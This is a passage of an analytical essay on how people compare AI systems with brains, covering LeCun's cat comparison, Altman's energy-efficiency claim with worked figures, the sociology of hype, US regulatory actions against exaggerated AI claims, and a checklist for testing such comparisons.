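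One slide showed an image that Meta's generator had made from a request for a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. Less than three years later, Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude. LeCun was wrong about mathematics, and the models' success there also counts against Liu's view that progress was levelling off.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that some systems now reason by producing many candidate answers and having a second network choose the best, and that these are no longer pure language models. He has a point, since his slide allowed that a major redesign might fix the problem. But developers got these results by adding to the kind of model he had called doomed, and most of them never abandoned it.

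On physical tasks his expectations have held up much better. In Paris he noted that there were still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person can, and that no machine could match a ten-year-old or a house cat. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun relates this to Moravec's paradox, which holds that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and the other way round. The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, who also used the retina to forecast human-level AI. At Davos in January, LeCun said that language models had succeeded "because language is easy" (Fortune, 2026).

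LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", which predict what will happen in a physical scene without predicting every detail. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes another computer scientist who changed course, Louis Castricato, who felt he was hitting a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion, but it also reports that research from LeCun's own circle found current world models to be brittle, so he may be right that something is missing from today's AI without having found it.

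LeCun now states the comparison more carefully. He told Manyika that today's AI doesn't come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". The claim about the physical world is easy to defend, but the claim about planning is harder, because writing a long proof and breaking into a computer network both take planning. Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that Claude models had broken into the networks of real organisations during security tests. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun was still unworried. Comparing AI to a cat's brain is a poor way to decide how worried to be, because AI can break into computer networks even if it understands the physical world less well than a cat does.

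## Sam Altman on the energy it takes to train a human

LeCun compared the data that a child and a language model take in. In February 2026, Sam Altman compared the energy that people and AI use, and concluded that AI had probably caught up with people. He gave no figures, but there are enough public numbers to work out the comparison. AI can come out far behind a person or hundreds of times ahead, depending on what is counted.

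### What he said in New Delhi

Altman was in India for an AI summit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that at an Indian Express event on 20 February, the newspaper group's executive director, Anant Goenka, asked him about claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges.

In the reply quoted by Business Today (2026), Altman said the figure was "way, way, way less" than even one charge. He complained that people compare the energy needed to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, because a person needs 20 years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, to get smart. He also counted the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. He said the fair comparison is between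 the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer it, and that "probably AI has already caught up" on that measure.

He also conceded that people are right to worry about AI's total energy use, and said the world needs to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power.

Altman's remark about training a human and his claim about AI catching up on energy efficiency belong to different arguments. He brought up food and evolution to answer people who count the energy used to train a model, but his "fair comparison" leaves out training for both humans and AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026) combined the two arguments and interpreted him as saying that AI has caught up once evolution is counted.

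Many of the reactions were moral. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. In *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity*, Wong (2026) thought that likening raising a child to developing a product showed that the industry was out of touch with what it means to be human. Neither objection depends on whether the figures below are correct.

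### Twenty years of food

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is what one watt uses in an hour. An adult's body runs on about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and the brain accounts for about 20 of them. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so:

Body: 100 watts × 175,000 hours = 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh)

Brain: 20 watts × 175,000 hours = 3.5 MWh

Small children eat less than adults, so the figure for the body is slightly high.

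*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) cites 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, from 2020, and 433 MWh for BLOOM, a slightly larger model from 2022. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21,600 MWh, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Developers have trained larger models since, but they seldom publish the energy used.

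Raising a person also takes energy for things other than food. The last two rows of the table use American averages from *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024).

| What counts as a person's energy | MWh over 20 years | Upbringings per GPT-3 | Upbringings per Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 3.5 | 370 | 6,200 |
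| Whole body | 17.5 | 74 | 1,200 |
| Electricity used at home, US | 89 | 15 | 240 |
| All energy used per person, US | 1,760 | 0.7 | 12 |

The bottom row flatters the models somewhat, because it includes heat lost in power stations, while the models' figures cover only the electricity delivered.

Altman talked about food, which suggests using the second row. By that count, OpenAI used as much energy to train GPT-3 as 74 people need to grow up, and Meta used as much to train Llama as a small town's worth of children need.

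His argument is much stronger when the energy used in training is divided among all the answers a model gives. A developer can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes, whereas every person has to grow up separately. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT answered 10 million queries a day and that OpenAI retrained it every month. On those assumptions, training GPT-3 adds 4.3 watt-hours to each of the month's 300 million answers. Spread over 100 billion answers, the same training would add about a hundredth of a watt-hour to each.

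The 17.5 MWh of food used in raising a person can be spread over their working life in the same way. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, or 80,000 hours in total, it adds about 3.6 watt-hours to each minute of work. If each answer saves a minute of someone's work, GPT-3's training energy per answer falls below that figure after about 350 million answers, and Llama's does after about 6 billion. A popular chatbot can reach both totals quickly.

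This assumes that people grow up in order to work, which was part of what offended Altman's critics. It also leaves out failed experiments and models that developers soon replace. Outsiders rarely know how many answers a model has given. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) reports that the tools available for estimating the emissions of its own experiments were very limited, particularly for dividing the emissions from training a model among its queries.

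### Evolution on both sides

Including evolution makes the human figure much larger. If each of the hundred billion people Altman mentioned had lived for only 20 years, their bodies would have used 1.75 trillion MWh, more than a billion times the energy used to train GPT-3. The world's data centres, which use 415 million MWh of electricity a year according to TechSpot, would take about 4,200 years to use that much.

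But the people who built ChatGPT are descended from the same ancestors, and they trained it on text that other descendants wrote. Tom's Hardware made this objection when it wrote that "Aliens didn't provide the blueprints for ENIAC", one of the first electronic computers. If the energy used by evolution counts toward training a person, it also counts toward training a model, so it cancels out of the comparison.

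Cotra had a better reason than Altman to count evolution. Her forecast estimated how much computation developers might need to find a design for an intelligent system if they had to repeat evolution's search, and somebody might still have to do that computation. The energy used in human evolution has already been spent, whether a person or a chatbot answers the next question.

### A minute of thought

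For his "fair comparison", Altman had already published half of what is needed. In a June 2025 blog post, which Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Two months later Google gave 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. On the human side:

20 watts × 1 minute = 0.33 watt-hours

An average ChatGPT query therefore uses about as much energy as a brain does in a minute, and a typical Gemini prompt as much as a brain does in 43 seconds. The whole body uses these amounts in 12 and 9 seconds.

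It isn't obvious whether the comparison should include the body's energy. A brain can't work without a body, but the body would need most of that energy even if the person were watching television. Google had to make a similar choice about what to count. Its figure of 0.24 watt-hours includes cooling and idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, while the AI chips alone used only 0.10. Comparing the chips alone with a whole body, or a whole data centre with a brain alone, biases the result.

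How long the person takes matters even more. Altman's "probably" is wrong for naming the capital of Peru. Someone who knows it can answer within two seconds, and their brain uses about 0.01 watt-hours in that time, a thirtieth of what an average ChatGPT query uses. His "probably" is reasonable for summarising a report, because someone who spends an hour on it uses 20 watt-hours in the brain alone, nearly 60 times as much as the query.

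The figures for the models are also uncertain. Altman did not explain how OpenAI had measured 0.34 watt-hours or what he counted as an average query, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, notes that he published the number before OpenAI released GPT-5. He was probably right about the phone, since an iPhone battery holds roughly 13 watt-hours, enough for almost 40 queries at his figure for each one.

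Some queries use far more energy than average. Popular Science's *Certain AI prompts generate 50x more CO₂ than others* reports a study that found high emissions came mainly from reasoning at length before answering. A prompt that used 50 times Altman's average would take 17 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 51 minutes and more than it takes to charge a phone. Few prompts are likely to be that far above average, because the study's fiftyfold gap was between its extremes.

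A commenter on Slashdot's *Sam Altman Would Like To Remind You That Humans Use a Lot* (2026) estimated that a typical day of programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes 1.3 kilowatt-hours. In eight hours, a programmer's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours and the whole body uses 0.8. If that rough estimate is right, the agent has to do about eight times as much work as the programmer to match the brain's energy efficiency, but less than twice as much to match the body's. It may well do so in either case, but the programmer who checks its work also uses energy.

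### Charging a writer's life to the page

Tomlinson and colleagues published the best-known attempt at such a comparison in the journal Scientific Reports. They measured greenhouse gas emissions instead of energy and found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

For the writer, they used a speed of 300 words an hour, which a magazine article had attributed to Mark Twain. At that speed, a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes. The average American emits about 15 tonnes a year, and they counted 50 minutes' worth of that, or 1,400 grams, as the page's emissions. For an illustrator, they divided a typical price of $200 by a typical rate of $62.50 an hour to get 3.2 hours of work, or 5,500 grams of emissions.

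They estimated 2.2 grams per ChatGPT query by adding 0.38 grams for running it, from an informal online estimate, to 1.84 grams for its share of the training. The training share is more than four-fifths of the total and depends on their guesses about traffic and retraining. They report that ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less per page than an American writer, but their figures of 1,400 grams for the writer and 2.2 grams for ChatGPT give a ratio of only about 640.

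Stefan Pauliuk criticized the method in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. (LCA is life cycle assessment, the standard way to add up a product's environmental effects.) His main objection was that a person's yearly emissions include holiday travel and home heating, which are unrelated to writing. The study's own figures support this objection. They assign only 180 grams to an Indian writer who produces the same page at the same speed, an eightfold difference that comes entirely from how people live in the two countries.

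Those emissions also continue if ChatGPT writes the page. As another Slashdot commenter wrote, workers who lose their jobs to AI don't go away, and they still need food and water.

Tomlinson and two of his co-authors defended the study's approach in their later paper with Shaolei Ren. They argued that an employer in effect rents part of a person's life but pays a salary that supports all of it, so environmental accounts should cover all of it too. This is a fair way to work out the emissions from supporting a society's writers. It doesn't show how emissions change when a writer starts using ChatGPT, which is what most people will take the headline to mean.

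In that paper they compared a person with Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized model from Meta, which they estimated uses about 20 watt-hours to write a 500-word page. They assumed the person would take 100 minutes to write the page, and they left out the energy used to train either one. The first two rows below use the same method for the brain and the body, and the other rows come from the paper.

| What the person is charged for | Watt-hours per page | Compared with the model |
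|---|---|---|
| Brain | 33 | 1.7 times |
| Whole body | 167 | 8.5 times |
| Electricity used at home, India | 66 | 3.4 times |
| Electricity used at home, US | 850 | 44 times |
| All energy used per person, US | 16,800 | 860 times |

Changing only the country makes the ratio vary 500-fold. Ren and colleagues chose 44 rather than 860 to be cautious. The estimate of the model's energy use could easily change too, since 20 watt-hours is nearly 60 times Altman's figure for an average query, and the length of the answer alone can't explain a gap that large.

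Even a narrow comparison can favour AI. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated that running a laptop for the time a person takes to write a 250-word page causes 27 grams of emissions, about 12 times as much as the ChatGPT query. Pauliuk expected AI to do much better per page, but he pointed out that people generate many AI drafts and pick one, whereas the figure for human writing speed already allows for corrections. A dozen drafts would cancel ChatGPT's advantage over the laptop.

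Tomlinson and colleagues mention that, by their own method, someone who spends a minute typing a request to ChatGPT and waiting for the answer is responsible for 30 grams, about 15 times as much as the AI, but they left this out of the headline ratio. If it is included, the American writer's 1,400 grams is only about 44 times the total for the AI-assisted page. If the person then spends ten minutes checking and correcting the text, the ratio falls to about four.

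Quality therefore matters as much as energy, because a worse draft takes longer to fix. Tomlinson and colleagues accepted that the comparison fails if AI can't do the job. Their example was an original, heavily referenced article on a niche scientific topic, for which they called AI's cost "effectively infinite". The comparison also fails for some work that people haven't managed to do, such as the mathematical problems that AI had solved by late 2026 after people had failed for decades.

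*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for programming, where coding with a language model's help had about 33 times the carbon footprint of coding by hand. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they cover different tasks, but either ratio would be misleading as a general statement about AI and people.

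### A brain against a data centre

People who think AI is wasteful make the opposite selection. One Slashdot commenter compared a 15-watt brain with a 100-megawatt data centre. At 20 watts per brain, the data centre uses as much power as 5 million brains, but it also serves many people at once. At 0.34 watt-hours per query, 100 megawatts is enough for about 290 million queries an hour. If a person needs a minute for each query, matching that rate would take about 4.9 million people. Their brains would use nearly as much power as the data centre, because the comparison is again between one query and one minute of brain activity.

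The data centre looks less efficient if it is training a model, or if people could have answered the questions in a few seconds. But its total power can't show that it is inefficient unless we also know how much work it does.

Total power does matter for the worry Altman called fair. Fortune (2025) reported in September that OpenAI was planning sites that would draw 10 to 17 gigawatts, and an energy engineer at Cornell compared the upper figure to the power used by Switzerland and Portugal together. Divided among a billion users, that is 10 to 17 watts each, a little less than a brain uses.

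Even 10 gigawatts could power about 700 billion queries a day at 0.34 watt-hours each, or more than 80 for every person on Earth. OpenAI is presumably planning for much heavier work, such as training new models and running agents, so the energy used by an average query in 2025 is a poor guide to how much electricity AI will need.

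## What the cases share, where they differ and who gains

Altman compared energy, LeCun compared synapses and Kurzweil compared operations per second. Each had to pick one number for the machine and one for the brain when others were available. The table lists their choices and those in the other cases, along with figures that were left out. Some of the omitted figures were public, including Kurzweil's and Cotra's.

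| Who made the claim | Figure chosen | Figure left out or played down | Conclusion invited | What they could gain | Who or what corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 operations per second for a brain | His own 10^19 for a more detailed simulation | $1,000 buys a brain's computing power by about 2023 | Readers, reputation | Chip prices, which fell more slowly than he predicted |
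| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion neurons | A simulation at least 83 times slower than real time | A machine close to a cat's mind | Military research funds, prestige | Modha's own blog, then Markram's letter |
| Cotra, 2020 | Algorithms that halve their computing needs every two to three and a half years | The 16 months measured in her main source | Transformative AI in about 2050 | A basis for her employer's grants | Cotra in 2022, then Alexander and others |
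| Cerebras, 2021 | Storage for 120 trillion parameters | The size of any model it had trained | AI on the scale of a brain | Customers, investors | The company's later specifications |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Tenfold yearly growth in effective compute | Uneven results on real tasks | An automated AI researcher by 2027 | Readers, clients for his investment firm | Critics of the labels; the date is still open |
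| LeCun, 2024 | 1.6 trillion synapses in a cat | Counts several times higher | Human-level AI is far away | Support for his own line of research | AI's results in mathematics, in part |
| Altman, 2026 | Energy for one answer | Energy for training | AI is as efficient as a person | Customers, tolerance of data centres | Critics, though nobody has settled the ratio |

### Choices that recur

Companies tend to choose the measure on which their machine compares best with a brain. IBM used the number of synapses for its largest simulation, while Intel used the number of neurons for Hala Point, which has few synapses per neuron.

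The comparison also needs an estimate of the brain that supports the claim. Cerebras's machine was larger than a human brain only according to the lowest of the usual estimates of the brain's synapse count. LeCun also used a low count, but for the opposite purpose. Both figures are within the ordinary range, so neither proves that anyone deliberately chose a low number.

The choice of estimate matters more for some kinds of claim than for others. Kurzweil's price curve is so steep that even a thousandfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves his date by only eight years. A claim that a machine matches a brain is more sensitive to the estimate, because it is false if the machine's figure is lower than the brain's. LeCun's comparison of GPT-4 with a cat is of this kind, and other reasonable counts would have reversed it.

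People who make these comparisons usually leave their audience to infer what a machine can do from its capacity. IBM and Cerebras never said that their machines could think like a cat or a person, so they could deny having promised it. Markram and Aschenbrenner did predict abilities, which was riskier for them but more useful to everyone else, because people could later check the predictions.

The qualifications missing from the headlines were often available on the day of the announcement, in Modha's blog, Lie's slides for chip engineers and Google's chart captions. So the organisations knew about the problem and specialists could find out, but general readers, who most needed the warning, were the least likely to see it.

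### Different reasons for comparing

Cerebras, Graphcore and Google were selling machines or time on them. Expert buyers have some protection because they can ask for a test on their own work before spending millions, but people who read about the machine in a newspaper aren't buying it and don't run that test.

Markram was asking for public money, and his funder, the European Commission, had no such protection. It could not try out a simulated brain before paying for one, so it had to judge his promise to build one, which many neuroscientists already doubted.

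Moravec and Cotra were trying to work out a date, and they published their inputs, so critics could identify which number was wrong. Nobody could do that with Scott's whale comparison. Cotra made her forecast in good faith, but it was still inaccurate. Her main error made AI look further away, whereas hype usually means making it look closer.

Altman was answering an accusation, and LeCun was arguing against hype. A comparison that works as a reply can mislead when someone turns it into a standalone claim, as journalists did with Altman's remark about food and evolution. LeCun turned his own comparison into such a claim when he used the cat to suggest that human-level AI is far away.

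### How expectations bring in money

Sociologists were studying how promises attract resources to new technologies well before the current AI boom. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argues that expectations attract interest and investment, guide research and make it look legitimate. Harro van Lente, one of the co-authors, had earlier described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough people accept that something is possible, funders ask for it and researchers have to deliver it.

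DARPA's SyNAPSE programme, for example, set targets for neurons and synapses, which turned a comparison with the brain into a specification. IBM received about $53 million from the programme between 2008 and 2014. These targets make IBM's "cat" comparison look less like a publicity stunt and more like a response to what its funder wanted, although DARPA did not require IBM to put the comparison in a press release.

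Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. They used the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough. Researchers who produce a result are uncertain about it because they know what could be wrong with it. People who use the result are more confident because they don't see how it was made. Outsiders and rivals are also uncertain, often for different reasons. Brown and Michael added that a scientist can move between these positions, expressing doubts to colleagues and confidence to investors, without feeling any contradiction.

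That fits the difference between Lie's slides and Cerebras's press release, and between Modha's blog and IBM's. It also helps explain Romero's mistake about GPT-4, since he used Feldman's number without being able to see where it came from.

Brown and Michael also point out that entrepreneurs can gain from a rising share price straight away, while investors, patients and governments bear the losses if the technology later fails. In November 2021, less than three months after announcing its brain-scale computer, Cerebras raised $250 million at a valuation of more than $4 billion. Investors had other reasons to want shares in a company with an unusual chip, so the timing does not show that the brain comparison helped. Graphcore made a bigger promise four months later, but ended up selling itself for less than its investors had put in.

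Prestige matters too, especially to researchers. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) treats the research community as a main source of AI hype, which it defines as claims about performance or ability without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. By that definition, Markram's claim about a talking hologram was hype, but IBM's neuron count was not, because the count was correct. The definition therefore misses the most common trick in these cases, which is to use a correct number to suggest something false.

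Vague language can have the same effect without any numbers. In *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, Bavaresco objects that "brain-inspired" could refer to the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, or to a region that processes simple visual features. It could also refer to anything from single neurons to whole circuits. Bavaresco adds that people hear only about the brain-inspired ideas that worked, though researchers abandoned many others for each one that did.

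Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a broader argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He uses "deep hype" to mean promises about a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now. This lets them attract investment for much longer than ordinary hype. Venture capitalists benefit because they make money from companies whose value lies mostly in what they might become.

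Several of the cases don't fit this description. Markram gave himself ten years, Graphcore named 2024, and Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999. Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote that AGI lacked technical feasibility, which is much harder to defend after what AI did in mathematics in 2026. But he is right that the goal is badly defined. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model in September 2026. He also reports that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacked essential abilities. A comparison with the brain makes such a goal sound measurable because it supplies a number to reach, such as the number of connections in a brain.

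### Meta's laboratory and the press

On 10 June 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to announce a laboratory devoted to "superintelligence". On Bluesky, the newspaper described superintelligence as "a hypothetical system that exceeds the powers of the human brain".

In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist and freelance writer Burnett (2025) criticised the post phrase by phrase. He concluded that the "breaking news" was a rumour about preparations to announce an effort to build something that might never exist. He complained that nobody can say what it means to be more powerful than a brain. If power means watts, any working language model is already more powerful, because a brain needs only about 20.

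Burnett's second complaint is better than his first. Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI within days of the report, and announced the laboratory before the end of the month, so the rumour was accurate and important. Burnett mocked wording such as "is said to be" and "hypothetical", but these are qualifications that writers usually leave out. His point about watts also depends on a small change of wording, because the newspaper wrote "powers", which means abilities. But he is right that readers couldn't tell which abilities the newspaper meant, or how anyone would know that a system had exceeded them.

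Burnett assumes that Meta gained a higher share price and the newspaper gained traffic. He gives no evidence for either, and the effect of one phrase would be hard to isolate from that of a $14 billion investment in the same week. Better evidence exists that companies shape what journalists write about. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* covers eight months of AI reporting by six British news outlets in 2018. According to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, it found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found AI coverage to be largely positive.

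Those figures mostly predate ChatGPT, but the reliance on companies seems to have continued. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that people in the commercial technology industry had a disproportionate influence. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, based on more than 50 articles, cites a Financial Times report on software for supervising exams remotely that quoted almost nobody except the software's makers.

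Other studies suggest that journalists are more critical than this. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of US, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 that found more critical reporting than earlier researchers had assumed. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the moral of nearly 13,000 English-language articles, about 8,900 of them on AI. North American newspapers were far more likely to publish cautionary stories than those in China, India or the Middle East. About 33% of their AI articles were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% elsewhere.

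Much of that gap reflects how North American newspapers write in general. They were less negative about AI than about other subjects, where 41% of their articles were negative. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the regional difference in cautionary morals fell from 15 percentage points to 5.

Articles that warn about AI can also hype it. A report that machines will soon outthink people and take their jobs requires as much faith in AI's abilities as an advertisement does. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, found "AI versus human" among the six main narratives in English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024. The claim that a machine has overtaken the brain fits that narrative well, whether the journalist welcomes the prospect or fears it.

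Exaggeration does not always attract more readers, since Romero's correction about GPT-4 drew more views than his original article. But the chart with the enormous circle reached far more people than either, and had the advantage of being understandable in two seconds.

### Whether the claimants believe it

Incentives may not explain everything. If they did, people who work in AI would be more cautious in private than in public, and some evidence suggests they are not. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of Anthropic staff and American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

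*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults sampled had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. It would be strange for employees to pretend to believe that their own jobs are about to change so much.

But sincere people can still be biased. Someone who thinks AI will soon make great discoveries is more likely to apply to Anthropic, and after joining will work among people who agree. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, so employees who own shares also have a financial reason to be optimistic. The survey can't separate these influences from what staff learn by using the models at work. It also provides no direct evidence about Feldman or Markram.

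A few of the claimants have put their own money behind their claims, which is evidence that they believe them. In 2002 Kurzweil publicly bet $10,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm focused on AGI around the time his essay appeared, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. He gains if other investors come to share his view, which gives him a motive to exaggerate and is a reason to check his figures. But his fund loses money if he is wrong about where AI is going, so he also has a reason to want an accurate forecast.

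A claim can be true even when it serves the speaker's interests. It suited OpenAI for Altman to play down parameter counts, and he was right. But knowing the speaker's motive can help a reader guess which figures are missing. A manufacturer will probably quote a speed at low precision, so it makes sense to ask what the precision was. An admission is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when Nvidia's chief scientist weakened his company's sales pitch by explaining how little of a thousandfold gain came from better manufacturing.

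Critics have motives as well. Markram was IBM's rival and wanted support for his own simulation. LeCun's criticism of language models was awkward for Meta, which was building them, but it strengthened the case for the kind of research that investors later gave his start-up more than $1 billion to do. Brown and Michael noticed this pattern in their interviews. A scientist who warned that stem cells would disappoint, just as animal organs had, was also making it harder for the new field to find support. Even scholars of hype are building a field, and they held their first conference in September 2025 at the university where Belsunces Gonçalves works. These motives don't make the critics wrong, and IBM's network was in fact nothing like a cat.

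### What US regulators have done

American regulators have taken action against several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 it acted against Presto Automation, which had said its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, although workers had to step in on the vast majority of them. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by passing off the manual work of overseas contractors as AI.

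The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced five AI cases together in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In April 2025, under a new administration, the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though it scored 53% in a test. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. That case was about how customers might use a product, so the reversal doesn't mean companies can now exaggerate freely.

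Neither agency appears to have brought a case over a comparison with a brain, but their rules could cover such a comparison. The FTC can act against an advertisement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision, even if the advertisement only implies the false claim. The agency also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. A company that sells shares can break securities law with an accurate statement if the statement leaves out a fact that investors need to avoid being misled.

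Courts usually treat vague boasting as something no sensible buyer relies on, and "brain-scale" would probably count as boasting. "Supports models of up to 120 trillion parameters" is a factual claim, and a regulator could ask Cerebras what evidence it had. But Cerebras had a design that would provide the storage, and nobody has shown that the claim misled a buyer. Google's comparison with El Capitan was specific and lopsided, but most people who rent thousands of AI chips know to ask about numerical precision.

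A company would face more legal risk if it told consumers that its model had as many connections as a brain and could therefore do a professional's job. That would repeat DoNotPay's claim and add a connection count, which would not qualify as a test of the model's work. These rules largely don't cover LeCun's comparison to a cat or Aschenbrenner's to a high schooler, because a speech or an essay about the future of AI is not an advertisement for a product.

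## How to check a claim that compares a machine with a brain

Regulators rarely deal with comparisons between machines and brains, so people who come across one have to check it themselves. They could find most of the errors in the cases above by asking seven questions:

1. What does the speaker count on each side? A "brain-scale" machine may match a brain in neurons, synapses, operations per second or energy, and a machine that leads on one of these is often far behind on another. IBM's 2012 simulation had six times as many neurons as a person but, by the highest estimate of the brain's total, only 14% as many synapses.
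2. Do the units, precision and boundaries match? Google's pod looked 24 times as fast as El Capitan, but at equal precision it was half as fast. Boundaries matter most for energy, where a speaker can set a chip against a whole body, or a brain against a whole data centre.
3. Does the conclusion hold for the whole range of brain estimates? The usual synapse counts differ tenfold, and the ends of Carlsmith's range for operations per second differ by a factor of 10,000. If the conclusion holds only at one end, it depends on the speaker's choice of estimate.
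4. What does the same measure imply about earlier machines? If an old machine did well on it and could do very little, the measure is a poor guide to capability. Persia and BaGuaLu are useful test cases for parameter counts.
5. Does the figure concern storing a model, running it or training it? Cerebras's 120 trillion parameters were a storage capacity, and the company had not trained a model of that size.
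6. Which tasks has the system done? Most people who hear the comparison want to know what the machine can do, and results on tasks are direct evidence of that.
7. Did anyone fix the yardstick before knowing the result? When Kurzweil reported in 2024 that progress was on schedule, he had just cut his estimate of the brain's computing power to a hundredth of the earlier figure.

A claim can still be true if the speaker hasn't answered all of these, but the gaps show which figures to ask for.

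### A tenth of the brain's connections

One claim from 2026 is that an AI model with about ten trillion parameters has a tenth of the brain's connections. The first thing to check, before the arithmetic, is whether such a model exists.

The number circulated as the parameter count of Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) traces it to a report on the website Geeky Gadgets, and found no announcement, press release or technical paper from Anthropic to support it. AI Magicx, a company that sells access to AI tools, still presented the count as fact. Its *Claude Mythos 5* told software developers that models now had more parameters than the human brain has synapses.

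Elon Musk's company xAI is more open about size. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. In April 2026 he announced a planned model with 10 trillion, which is the closest thing to a disclosed count of that size. But in July, according to BASENOR's *xAI's 2T Model*, the company's current model had 1.5 trillion and the next one, still in training, had 2 trillion.

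Other figures are outsiders' estimates, and some are good. Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a table of AI models, put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 3 trillion parameters months before Musk gave the same number. But he picked that example himself to show that his method works, so it isn't a fair sample of his record. Another approach is to ask a model obscure factual questions and infer its size from how many it gets right. One such estimate puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, but it extends a trend from models of known size to models whose developers keep the size secret.

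The ten trillion is therefore a rumour, though not an absurd one. Suppose it is correct:

| Synapses in a human brain | Who has used this count | Model's share, all parameters | Model's share, if it uses 3% of them at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | Kurzweil, Cerebras | 10% | 0.3% |
| 600 trillion | Stone | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 trillion | Merkle, Markram | 1% | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that the model is a mixture of experts and uses the same proportion of its parameters for each token as Kimi K2.6 does. Nobody outside the company could know whether this is true. "A tenth" is correct only in the table cell that uses the lowest synapse count and includes every parameter.

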